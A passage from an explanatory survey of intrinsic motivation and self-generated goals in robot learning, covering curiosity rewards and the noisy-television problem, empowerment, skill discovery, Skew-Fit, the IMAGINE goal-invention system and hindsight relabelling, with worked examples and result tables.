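| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 62.5% | 100% |
| Place an object in a tray | 25% | 75% |
| Put a lid on a pot | 37.5% | 87.5% |

An earlier method that also imagines its goals never got above 17% on any of these tasks. The percentages in the table are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests only about eight test attempts per task, but an improvement on all five tasks is unlikely to be luck.

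The robot discovered which familiar outcomes were possible in a new scene and how to reach them with an unfamiliar handle or lid, but it didn't discover new kinds of outcome. Every recording ended in success at the sort of task the robot would later face, so the people who collected the recordings had in effect already chosen what was worth doing. The imagined goals also depended on the recordings. Given a new drawer with a different colour and handle, the model generated images of the familiar red drawer, open and shut. In simulation, some of the failed samples changed an object's shape or colour, which the robot couldn't do however much it practised.

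People draw on earlier experience in a similar way, and they learn much faster. In *Rediscovering Affordance*, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people a small device that looked like a slider but worked only as a button. In each round, participants said what they thought the device allowed and then tried one action. Twenty-two began by trying to slide it. Within two to four rounds, 23 of the 24 had identified pressing, and the other concluded that the device did nothing. Participants said that after the first failure they relied less on how the device looked and more on imagining how it might move.

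Liao and colleagues gave a similar problem to a simulated arm that had already learned to use ordinary buttons and sliders. It needed nearly 40 updates to its policy to succeed 90% of the time. The gap is wider than 40 to 4, because one such update normally draws on many attempts. Liao and colleagues offer three explanations: the participants had spent their lives handling such devices, they could combine several ways of judging an object where the model had only one, and people are good at learning from a few examples. But the participants already knew what pressing was, so they had to work out which familiar action applied, which is easier than discovering an action or an outcome for the first time.

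Some systems from 2026 get their earlier experience from large pretrained models. *ProactiveVLA* (2026) gives the robot no task, but prompts it to test how cabinets, drawers and knobs open and close, then propose its own goals, and finally combine skills it has already verified. In *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026), a vision-language model receives an image and the task, and can add a new affordance such as "traversable" to the robot's list. Both approaches save a lot of blind trial and error, but the candidate actions and affordances come from human language. The *ProactiveVLA* prompt already mentions opening, closing, grasping and moving. The second system can add an affordance without touching anything, so the new entry is a guess until the robot tries it.

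### How exploration misleads a robot

If a robot's sensors miss an effect, such as the click of a button, the robot records the same data as if nothing had happened. What it measures therefore limits what it can discover, even when nobody supplies a reward. *Unsupervised Learning of Effective Actions in Robotics* (2024), for instance, derives a set of actions from their effects without a reward function, but the method's designers still decide which measurements count as effects.

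More sensors help an agent discover affordances. Kilic and colleagues point out that an agent can distinguish pushing an object to a spot from lifting it there if it records the whole movement, but not if it records only final positions. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot whose depth camera gives poor readings touches things to locate them. A language model can also suggest what to measure, such as how an object responds to contact. But *Continual Growth of Autonomous Robots through Independent and Parallel Large-Small Model Collaboration* (2026) warns that a good hypothesis is useless if the robot can't adequately measure the result.

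An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take a chance effect for control. Sometimes the result is an affordance that appears and then vanishes. Manoury and colleagues deliberately let their robot create affordances from little evidence, practise them, and delete the ones that turn out to be false. In the table example, this should remove "ball at the left edge", but perhaps not "the ball has moved". To catch that error, the arm would also need to record what happens when it keeps still. The experiments with cylinders and coloured shapes barely test for this, since nothing in them moves until the agent acts.

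Learned affordances may also not hold for new objects. When Baldassarre and colleagues added circles late in the exploration phase, none of the three versions properly learned that the circles allowed no action. The agent had already learned that squares and rectangles of the same colours could move and change colour, and it applied those expectations to the circles.

Changing the robot's body causes a similar problem. A weak gripper can't lift everything that a strong one can, so the robot can confidently predict a successful grasp and then fail. Training on videos of people has the same drawback. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that a system can correctly identify where and how to interact with an object and still produce a motion that the robot can't carry out.

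In *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map*, Wulkop, Özdemir and colleagues (2025) conclude that each robot should learn from its own attempts. Their simulated robot explores living rooms, trying to pick up or push what it finds. It earns reward for reaching new places and for its first success with each object, and loses reward for failed actions. It also builds a three-dimensional map that tracks individual objects. If it lifts a cup once, it can label that cup as liftable in every image of it, from any angle.

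In rooms it hadn't seen before, the robot recognised 47% of the objects it could pick up, compared with 12% for an earlier method without a map. The map didn't help with pushing, where the robot recognised 43% of the pushable objects and the earlier method 51%. The simulator supplied, among other things, the two interactions, the outlines of the objects and whether each attempt had worked. The map also can't represent "open" or "slice", because it models objects as rigid. Wulkop and colleagues propose moving the model to a real robot through more practice in the real world, using a library of skills made for that robot.

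## Choosing a reward that comes from the agent itself

An arm that explores without a task still needs a reward to maximize, and its designers have to choose the formula. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain what makes such a reward intrinsic. It compares pieces of information, such as a prediction and an outcome, whatever they are about. They count hunger as extrinsic, even though it arises inside the animal, because it drives the animal towards something specific outside. An intrinsic reward also depends on the agent's history. The reward for opening a drawer might be large the first time and zero the hundredth, whereas the reward for winning at chess is always 1.

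Designers often combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in a weighted sum, r = αr_int + βr_ext. If β is 0, the agent gets no extrinsic reward.

### Surprise and the rolling ball

The simplest intrinsic reward is the world model's prediction error:

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖

Here ŝ′ is the next state that the model predicted and s′ is the state that followed. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991. The reward leads the arm to whatever its model predicts worst. The arm earns a large reward the first time it slides the drawer open, but after a dozen pulls the model predicts the drawer's motion well, and the arm moves on to something else.

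The method fails with the ball. Suppose the ball rolls left or right every second with equal probability. If left counts as 1 and right as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the error stays at 0.5. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next picture.

A different reward, information gain, measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

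IG = KL( p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ) )

The symbol θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, such as the ball's chance of rolling left. The agent believes p(θ) before it sees the data D, and p(θ | D) afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two beliefs are, and is zero if they are the same.

We can compare the two rewards by measuring surprise in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to what happened. Suppose the arm starts by treating every possible chance of "left" as equally likely, and half of the rolls so far have gone left. It starts with the same assumption about the chance of the button going down, but the button goes down every time.

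| Earlier observations | Surprise at the ball's next roll | Expected information gain from that roll | Surprise at the button's next press |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |

An arm that seeks surprise will end up watching the ball, because each roll still gives 1 bit of surprise when everything else gives almost none. But if it seeks information gain instead, it will eventually stop watching. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves the general relation: expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the randomness that learning cannot remove. In the first row, those two parts are 0.279 and 0.721 bits. As the arm learns, the first shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards 1 bit.

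To compute information gain, an agent has to keep track of its beliefs about every way the world might work. Hou, An and Du (2025) note in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that this takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale up to camera images. Information gain can also reward an agent for learning about things it can't control. If the ball followed a complicated but regular track, the arm could earn reward for hours by learning to model the ball's motion, even though it can't affect it.

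### Cheaper substitutes

Disagreement among models is a rough stand-in for information gain. The designers train several world models on the same experience, each from a different random start, and reward the agent where their predictions differ:

r = Var_i [ f_i(s, a) ]

Early on, three models might predict a 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 chance that the ball rolls left, which is a variance of 0.082. After many rolls they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the variance falls below 0.0001. The ball's direction is still unpredictable, but the models' predictions are now nearly the same. The drawbacks are that training several models takes more computation, and that their predictions can match and all be wrong.

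Another approach ignores prediction and rewards novelty. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited a state, a common formula is

r = 1/√N(s)

so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This spreads the agent's visits widely, but it depends on what counts as a state. The drawer and the button have four combinations between them (open or shut, up or down). If the state also records which of 1,000 places the ball is in, there are 4,000 combinations, and an arm that never moves will see a thousand of them.

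With camera images, almost no state ever repeats exactly, so counting is useless. Random network distillation (RND) instead uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The reward is the remaining error, ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖². This error is larger for less familiar states, so it can stand in for an approximate count. However, random images keep looking unfamiliar, so an agent using RND can also get stuck at the television.

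Another approach still rewards prediction error, but measures it only on features that help the agent learn to infer which action it took from the states before and after. The ball's position is no help in inferring what the arm did, so the features should exclude it. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails if the agent holds a remote control. If pressing the button made a lamp flash in a random colour, the flash would reveal that the arm had pressed the button, but the colour would always cause prediction error.

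### Tests with noise added

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the maze's reward consistently after a long time.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, ran a more controlled comparison on a 30-by-30 grid. Every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same picture, so a model can learn it. In the right half, each cell shows a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the learnable half only. An untrained guess of 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

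| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---:|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, using the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the half of the grid it could have learned. Agents rewarded using visit counts, one-step improvement or RND on the pictures also did worse than an agent moving at random. This is partly because random moves work well on a grid with no walls, though they might not on a harder map. The poor result for visit counts is surprising, since an agent that seeks rarely visited cells should cover the learnable half at least as well as a random walk.

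The best practical method is Bhaskara and Wang's own. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much error will remain in each place once the world model has finished learning, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that level. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict, not what the picture looks like. Its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The method hasn't yet been tried outside this grid.

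Hou and colleagues used a standard problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. They added an action that freezes the car and replaces its sensor readings with random numbers. They measured what percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds each agent visited.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
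| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Improvement in prediction (learning progress) | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The feature method collapses, as expected from the remote-control argument. Disagreement does much better but still loses a third of its coverage. In theory the models' predictions for noise eventually converge, but the agent can waste a lot of time before they do. The learning-progress agent loses the least, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small, with only five runs and a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

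### An agent that predicts its own errors

Prediction error can still produce interesting behaviour in a world with little noise. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) modelled their experiment in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* on an infant's playroom. The agent was a simulated sphere with a camera, in a room ten metres square with one or two objects. It could move, turn, and apply forces to any object it could see within two metres. The objects came in 16 shapes, such as cones and cylinders.

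The agent had two networks. The world model took images from before and after an action and inferred the action. The self-model took the current images and a possible action, and predicted the world model's error over the next several steps. The agent chose action a with probability proportional to exp(βσ(a)), where σ(a) is the total error the self-model predicted after that action and β is a fixed positive number. The agent was therefore more likely to choose actions with higher predicted error.

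At first the agent mostly moved about at random, and the world model's error fell as it learned how the agent's movements changed the view. Then the error rose again, because the agent had begun to seek out objects, which are harder to predict. When there were two objects and the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent later gathered both and played with them together, but it didn't do this when the self-model predicted only five steps ahead.

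Haber and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same world model but acted at random:

| Measure | Random actions | Actions chosen with the self-model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frames with an object in reach and in view | 0.40% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy at inferring the force on an object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy at inferring its own forward motion | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy at recognising the 16 shapes | 12.3% | 28.5% |

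The last row gives the score of a simple classifier trained on what the agent's vision network had learned. Guessing would score about 6%. Training in rooms with two objects raised the score to 39.7%, so the agent's play made its vision more useful for a task the agent had never practised.

The agent had some help in discovering objects. Its list of actions already had separate entries for the forces on each object, so the designers had in effect built in the knowledge that objects exist and that the agent can push them. The experiment also has a minor version of the noisy-television problem. If the agent presses an object straight down into the floor, nothing moves however hard it presses, so it can't work out the force from the images and its error never goes away. A second version of the agent, which predicted future features of the scene, used a technique meant to fix this. Haber and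 colleagues say it was unclear whether the technique worked, and that version had an object in reach in only 12.8% of frames.

### Rewarding influence

The arm's designers could reward control directly. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

The mutual information I(A; S′ | s) is the number of bits you learn about the next state from knowing the action. H stands for entropy, or uncertainty, so the expression in brackets is the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

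If the arm can push or pull the drawer, and the drawer ends up in the intended position nine times in ten, the empowerment is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the drawer never stuck. If the arm nudges the ball left or right but the ball rolls at random either way, the empowerment is zero. It is also zero for the outcome "the ball has moved", because the ball moves whatever the arm does. The formal definition of an affordance wrongly included that outcome.

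*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the original version of empowerment, in which the agent commits to a sequence of n actions in advance and looks only at the final state. This version underrates an arm that could notice the drawer has stuck and pull again. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses a "closed-loop" version, in which the agent chooses among policies that respond to observations. Both versions are hard to compute because the number of possible sequences or policies grows very quickly with the number of steps.

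*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) interprets empowerment as preparedness, since an agent with many options is ready for many tasks. But the agent is rewarded for having options whether or not it uses them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can stay in a small area from which it can reach many states. For example, our arm might stay above the middle of the table, where it can reach everything, and never open the drawer.

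### Rewarding a varied set of skills

Skill discovery tries to make the agent use its options. Before each episode, the agent draws a label z at random, for example a number from 1 to 8, and its policy takes the label as an input. Training then increases the mutual information between labels and the states that the agent visits:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

This is high when someone who saw only the state could tell which label the agent had drawn. As *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) explains, the usual method, introduced by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues in 2018, trains a second network q to guess the label z from the state s. The agent's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing the label. With eight equally likely labels, the reward is 0 bits when q's guess is no better than chance and 2.85 bits when q gives the right label a probability of 0.9.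 The ball's position adds no reward, because it has no connection with the label.

The flaw is that the skills only have to be distinguishable. The arm could hold its gripper still at eight points a centimetre apart and earn nearly the full 3 bits. A 2024 method called METRA therefore rewards distance:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for successive states

The network φ turns each state into a point in an abstract space. One step can move the agent by at most 1 in this space, so states whose points are far apart must be many steps apart. The label z is now a direction in the space, and the agent earns reward by travelling that way, so eight nearly identical poses earn very little. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues that METRA is still closely related to maximising mutual information, and shows that a mutual-information method called CSF matches METRA's performance.

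Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, found two faults in these methods. The first is that they reuse old recordings with the labels the agent had at the time. Since φ keeps changing during training, a label that once meant "north" may now mean "east", and the agent learns the wrong thing from the old recordings. Their method, GenDa, relabels each recording based on the direction that the current φ assigns to it. The second fault is that the skills depend on absolute position, so a simulated humanoid that has learned to walk from the centre of the floor may fail when it starts anywhere else. GenDa removes most of the position information from the policy's input.

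They tested the skills on simulated bodies, mostly from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement problems. After training the skills without outside reward, they froze them and trained a controller to choose labels that would move the body to a given spot. The table gives the success rates, averaged over four runs.

| Body and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
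| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, hard maze | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Dog, hard maze | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Fish | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Humanoid, random start, from camera images | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

GenDa makes skills far more reusable, though its success rates are still low in the hard mazes and with camera images. All of these tasks also consist of getting from one place to another. Park and colleagues say that rewarding distance encourages large movements and hinders learning the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. This would seriously handicap an arm at a table, which would earn less reward for pressing the button than for sweeping objects onto the floor.

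By this measure, sweeping everything onto the floor also counts as a good skill. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue that unguided skill discovery often produces useless or hazardous behaviour because it explores dangerous regions as readily as any others. In their method, people label a few short stretches of behaviour as good, neutral or bad. The method then multiplies the agent's reward by a weight between 0 and 2, depending on how close the current state is to those in the labelled stretches. This helps, but it brings outside preferences back into the reward.

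### Curiosity in language models

Most of these rewards require a world model that keeps learning, and retraining a large network after every observation is slow. Language models offer a possible shortcut called in-context learning: they adjust their predictions to whatever is in their input, without any change to their weights. To find out how much one observation taught such a model, you can hide it from the input and see how much worse the later predictions get. Elmoznino and colleagues turned this into a reward:

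r_t = Σ [ log ρ(s_k | h_k) − log ρ(s_k | h_k without s_t) ], summed over all later steps k

Here ρ is the model's predicted probability and h_k is the history up to step k.

They prove that in general neither this nor any other formula built from a finite number of such predictions can give the true information gain. This is because an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the agent anything about how the world works. For example, seeing that the drawer is open now makes it easier to predict that it will be open in a second, even for an arm that already knows all about drawers. The model's predictions alone aren't enough to distinguish this effect from real learning.

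The problem disappears if the result of each action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. In this case, they prove that the reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer. They tested the reward on three problems: estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and discovering how potions transform stones in another game. Without noise, an agent rewarded for surprise did nearly as well at Mastermind as one trained directly on the task. When one colour of peg gave random feedback, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while the agent with the new reward still did well.

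These experiments used transformers trained specifically for each problem, not general-purpose chatbots. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models are often badly calibrated, which would distort the reward. A robot arm at a table is also outside the favourable case, because the effect of pulling a drawer depends on whether it is already open.

Other researchers have applied intrinsic rewards to a language model's own output. *UpSkill* (2026) uses mutual-information skill learning to make a model's answers to a problem more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that generating varied answers should not be called curiosity, because an agent can generate many different hypotheses, test them in any order and keep notes on the failures without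 considering which test would teach it the most.

They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and improves those predictions from what it observes. It chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and it keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its input. An open-ended curious agent also decides for itself what to investigate. They find that a reward for unusual wording fails the prediction condition, because it measures the model's text and not the world. Agents that store past experience in a memory usually fail the condition on choosing actions, because they act to complete the task rather than to improve their predictions.

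Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that in-context learning already improves predictions during an episode, but say that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context window fills up. They also say that the conditions are achievable. One system, WorldLLM, meets the first four by keeping a set of hypotheses in plain English and revising them as it explores. Rewarding plain prediction error worked better in WorldLLM than rewarding learning progress, which was hard to estimate.

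This dispute is partly about how to use a word. The condition on choosing actions is more substantial because it can be tested. An experimenter can give an agent two actions that are equally good for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. But a model trained on a great deal of scientific writing might pass this test without any curiosity reward, by imitating how good researchers choose experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore add that the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the agent's internal reward.

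### Drives and goals

Most of these rewards are closer to drives than to goals. Prediction error, novelty, information gain, disagreement and empowerment don't specify an outcome to aim at or a way to test whether the agent has reached it. The agent in the playroom spent most of its time with objects and brought them together, but its policy had no input for a request, so nobody could ask it to put the cone next to the cylinder. It couldn't set itself that task either. Once two objects became predictable, it would have had no reason to bring them together again.

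Skill discovery comes closer. The policy takes the label as an input, and the network that predicts the label serves as a kind of achievement test, so together they fit the formal definition of a goal. But label 3 means only whatever the arm did when it drew label 3, and Park and colleagues found that this meaning changes during training. The arm also draws its labels at random, regardless of which outcomes are worth reaching. Even with good skills, Park and colleagues' simulated bodies needed a separate controller and tens of thousands more training steps with an outside reward before they could go to a chosen spot.

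A drive can still help an agent that has no goals yet, because it might lead the arm to pull the drawer's handle for the first time. To make "drawer open" a goal, the agent then has to select that outcome from everything it has recorded.

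## Forming goals from experience and learning to reach them

A robot arm that has explored the table for a day has thousands of recordings, most of them unremarkable. Before it can practise opening the drawer on purpose, its builder has to decide how the arm will describe outcomes, how it will come up with new descriptions to use as goals, and how it will learn to achieve those goals.

### How to describe a goal

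The most common description of a goal is a list of target numbers, such as the coordinates where a red block should end up. This format doesn't suit a goal like "any block in the drawer", because no single set of coordinates captures it.

If the arm has only a camera, a neural network can compress each picture into a short list of numbers, called a code. A goal is then a particular code, and the arm has reached it when the code for the current picture is nearly the same. Nobody has to measure how far the drawer is open. But a picture of the open drawer also shows the ball in a particular place, and the arm has no way to mark the ball as irrelevant.

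A goal expressed as a sentence can leave out irrelevant details. For example, "the drawer is open" is true wherever a nearby ball is. A sentence can also express a relation, such as "sort objects by size". The classifier that tests whether the agent has reached the goal has to learn from situations that somebody has described in words.

A goal can also be a short program that reads the state and returns yes or no, so the same program both describes the goal and tests whether the agent has reached it. If the program keeps a record of earlier states, it can also count events and check their order, as in "press the button twice, then open the drawer".

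| Description | Expresses well | Expresses badly or not at all | Who supplies the achievement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target numbers | Exact positions | "Any block", choices between outcomes | Designers, who choose the features and the distance |
| Code for a picture | Anything the camera shows | One part of a scene with the rest left free | Designers choose the distance, and training decides what it measures |
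| Sentence | Categories and relations | Exact positions, outcomes with no words for them | A classifier trained on somebody's descriptions |
| Program | Counts, sequences, combinations | Anything missing from its variables | Whoever writes the program |

The survey by Colas and colleagues classifies 27 systems that choose their own goals. In 12 of them, the designers wrote both the goal descriptions and the test for whether a goal has been reached. In another nine, the agent learned the goal descriptions, but the designers still wrote the test. In the remaining six, the agent learned both.

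A hand-written test can easily mislead the agent. For example, a block resting against the outside of the drawer is only a centimetre from the inside, but the agent needs many movements to put it there. Some of those six systems therefore learn a distance that reflects how many steps it takes to get from one state to another.

### Generating goals from past pictures

The easiest way to get a new goal is to take an outcome from memory and try to repeat it. Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), a method from 2018, goes slightly further by generating new goals. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) explains how RIG works and where it fails. RIG trains a network to compress the robot's camera pictures into codes and to rebuild the pictures from them. A randomly drawn code then gives a plausible picture of the scene, which becomes the goal. The agent also uses the codes to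 represent its current state and compute its reward.

But the goals resemble whatever the robot has seen most. A robot that has just started learning rarely opens a door, so nearly all its pictures and nearly all the goals it imagines show the door shut. Practising those goals produces more pictures of a shut door. Pong and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated robot that pushed a puck, whose goals often left the puck at its starting position.

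Their remedy, Skew-Fit, gives rare pictures more weight when it trains the network that generates goals. If q(s) is the probability that the current network assigns to a picture s, the weight is

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α below zero

Suppose 90% of the arm's pictures show the drawer shut, 9% show it ajar, and 1% show it fully open. If the network has learned those proportions, the weights change the mix as follows:

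| Drawer | Share of recorded pictures | Share with α = −0.5 | Share with α = −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shut | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| Ajar | 9% | 22% | 33% |
| Fully open | 1% | 7% | 33% |

With α = −1, a third of the arm's goals now show the drawer fully open. The arm practises opening it, records more pictures of it open, and trains the network again. Pong and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the goals eventually spread evenly over every state the robot can reach, even though nobody told it which pictures are possible. One condition is that the states the robot ends up in are at least as varied as the goals it sets, which would not hold if the robot ignored its goals and sat still.

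Like skill discovery, Skew-Fit aims to maximise a form of mutual information, which is high when the agent sets varied goals and its final state reveals which goal it had. But the goals are pictures instead of arbitrary labels, so after training a person can give the robot a picture of the result they want.

A real robot faced a door, with no goals from people and no reward for opening it. With plain RIG, it only began to open the door after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. In a simulated task of picking up a ball, most other methods succeeded about as often late in training as early on, whereas Skew-Fit's success rate rose steeply once the robot had picked up the ball a few times.

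None of these test scenes contained anything like our rolling ball. Skew-Fit gives extra weight to rare pictures whatever makes them rare, so a picture of the ball in an unusual corner would get as much as an equally rare picture of the open drawer. In their survey, Colas and colleagues mention a later proposal to steer such methods towards the parts of the goal space that the agent can control.

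### Inventing goals by recombining words

Networks trained on past pictures generate goals that resemble those pictures. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) tried to overcome this limit with IMAGINE, the program that recombines words from earlier goals. Its world is a flat simulated playground with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types that include dogs, cacti and sofas. The agent is a hand that can move and grasp things. It can also make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants grow by bringing them water only.

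At the end of each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent achieved, for example "grasp red lion". The agent adds this description to its list of goals and also uses the descriptions to train its test of whether it has achieved a goal.

To invent a goal, the agent looks for two sentences that differ by one word. After hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If it also knows "grasp green tree", it can form "grow green tree", which the caregiver has never said.

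The designers listed 256 achievable goals and kept the caregiver from ever mentioning some of them. They then measured how often the agent reached those held-out goals with each of two policy network designs. The figures are success rates averaged over ten runs.

| Policy network | Without invented goals | With invented goals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Processes each object separately | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Takes in the whole scene at once | 0.17 | 0.15 |

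Inventing goals raised success by about half, from 0.51 to 0.76, but only for an agent whose network could apply what it had learned about one object to another. Even without inventing goals, that agent reached half of the goals it had never been told about.

Practising invented goals helped the agent learn how to grow plants. The caregiver talked about growing animals but never about growing plants. Before the agent started inventing goals, it responded to a request to grow a plant by bringing food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it began setting itself the goal of growing plants, the agent's own achievement test gave a reward only when it brought water, and it gradually shifted towards water. The agent could correct itself without help because the test had generalised correctly before the policy did.

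Only 45% of the invented goals were achievable. The rest included impossible ones such as "grow red lamp", which led the agent to try feeding furniture. When Colas and colleagues made the invented goals less accurate, the agent still explored more than an agent that invented none, but its advantage on the held-out goals was no longer statistically significant. Goals made of random words didn't help with the held-out goals. A goal generator that proposed every held-out goal and nothing impossible did about as well as the word-swapping rule.

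The caregiver helped the agent a lot. It set out the objects the agent needed for its chosen goal and normally described every relevant outcome. But even when the caregiver gave all its descriptions in the first 10% of episodes and then left, the agent that invented goals did better on held-out goals than an agent that invented none and had the caregiver throughout.

"Grow green tree" was new to the agent, but the designers could score it because it was on their list of 256 sentences. Every invented goal that the agent could achieve was on that list. IMAGINE shows that an agent can go beyond the goals it has been told about and learn something useful by doing so, but not that it can go beyond what its designers' vocabulary can describe.

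RIG, Skew-Fit and IMAGINE are no longer current, but researchers have kept developing their ideas. Visuomotor Affordance Learning, the 2021 method that let a real robot arm practise on unfamiliar drawers, generates only outcomes that fit the scene in front of the robot. IMAGINE used no pretrained language models because it was meant to imitate how children learn. Later systems use such models to propose goals, with a far larger vocabulary than IMAGINE's three verbs and some nouns.

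### Learning from attempts that miss

Once the arm has goals, it needs policies that reach them. It can't train a separate policy for every goal defined by coordinates, because there are infinitely many. A goal-conditioned policy uses one network for all of them, so learning to push a block 8 cm also helps with pushing it 9 cm.

An untrained agent almost never reaches its goal, and it learns nothing if every attempt earns a reward of 0. Hindsight relabelling, which became widely used after a 2017 paper on "hindsight experience replay", makes failed attempts useful for learning. After an attempt, the agent replaces its original goal with the outcome it reached and recalculates the rewards.

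Suppose the red block is 10 cm from the left edge of the table, and the arm's goal is to move it to 30 cm, give or take 1 cm. The arm makes three moves and leaves the block at 18 cm.

| Step | Action | Block before | Block after | Reward for goal "30 cm" | Reward for goal "18 cm" |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Move the gripper behind the block | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Push right | 10 cm | 14 cm | 0 | 0 |
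| 3 | Push right | 14 cm | 18 cm | 0 | 1 |

The relabelling goes like this:

1. The arm stores the three steps with the original goal. Every reward is 0, so nothing in the data favours pushing over waving the gripper in the air.
2. It reads off where the block ended up, 18 cm, and writes that in as the goal for all three steps. The recorded positions and actions stay as they were.
3. It runs the achievement test again with the new goal. The third step now earns 1.
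4. It trains on the relabelled steps. With a discount γ of 0.9, the total reward from step 3 onwards is 1, from step 2 it is 0.9, and from step 1 it is 0.81. The arm learns that when the goal is to the right of the block, getting behind the block and pushing right is a good idea.
5. On its next attempt at 30 cm, the policy takes "30 cm" as its input. Because the same network handles both goals, what it learned about 18 cm makes pushing right more likely.

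The arm could also relabel the first two steps with the goal "14 cm" and get a second successful example from the same recording. The 18 cm label is valid because those movements put the block there.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't relabel its experience this way, because it only receives the rewards for what it did and has no access to the function that computes them. An agent that sets its own goals has its own test of whether a goal was achieved, and can apply it to any recording with any goal. Relabelling therefore fits easily into the standard training loop in the survey by Colas and colleagues. The agent chooses a goal, attempts it and stores the attempt. It then draws a batch of old steps, relabels them, computes the rewards and updates its policy. It may also update its goal descriptions, its achievement test and its way of choosing goals. IMAGINE even relabels old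 recordings with goals it invented after making them.

Relabelling can't help if the gripper never touches the block, because the only outcome to relabel with is "10 cm", which the arm can reach by doing nothing. Relabelling can also make the arm seem to control the rolling ball. If the ball reaches the left edge while the arm is lifting a block, the relabelled recording counts as a success at "ball at the left edge", so lifting a block looks like a way to get the ball there. Correcting this would take many more recordings, including some where the arm lifts a block and the ball goes elsewhere. But even those will look like successes if the arm relabels each recording with wherever the ball ended up.

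### Latent Goal Analysis

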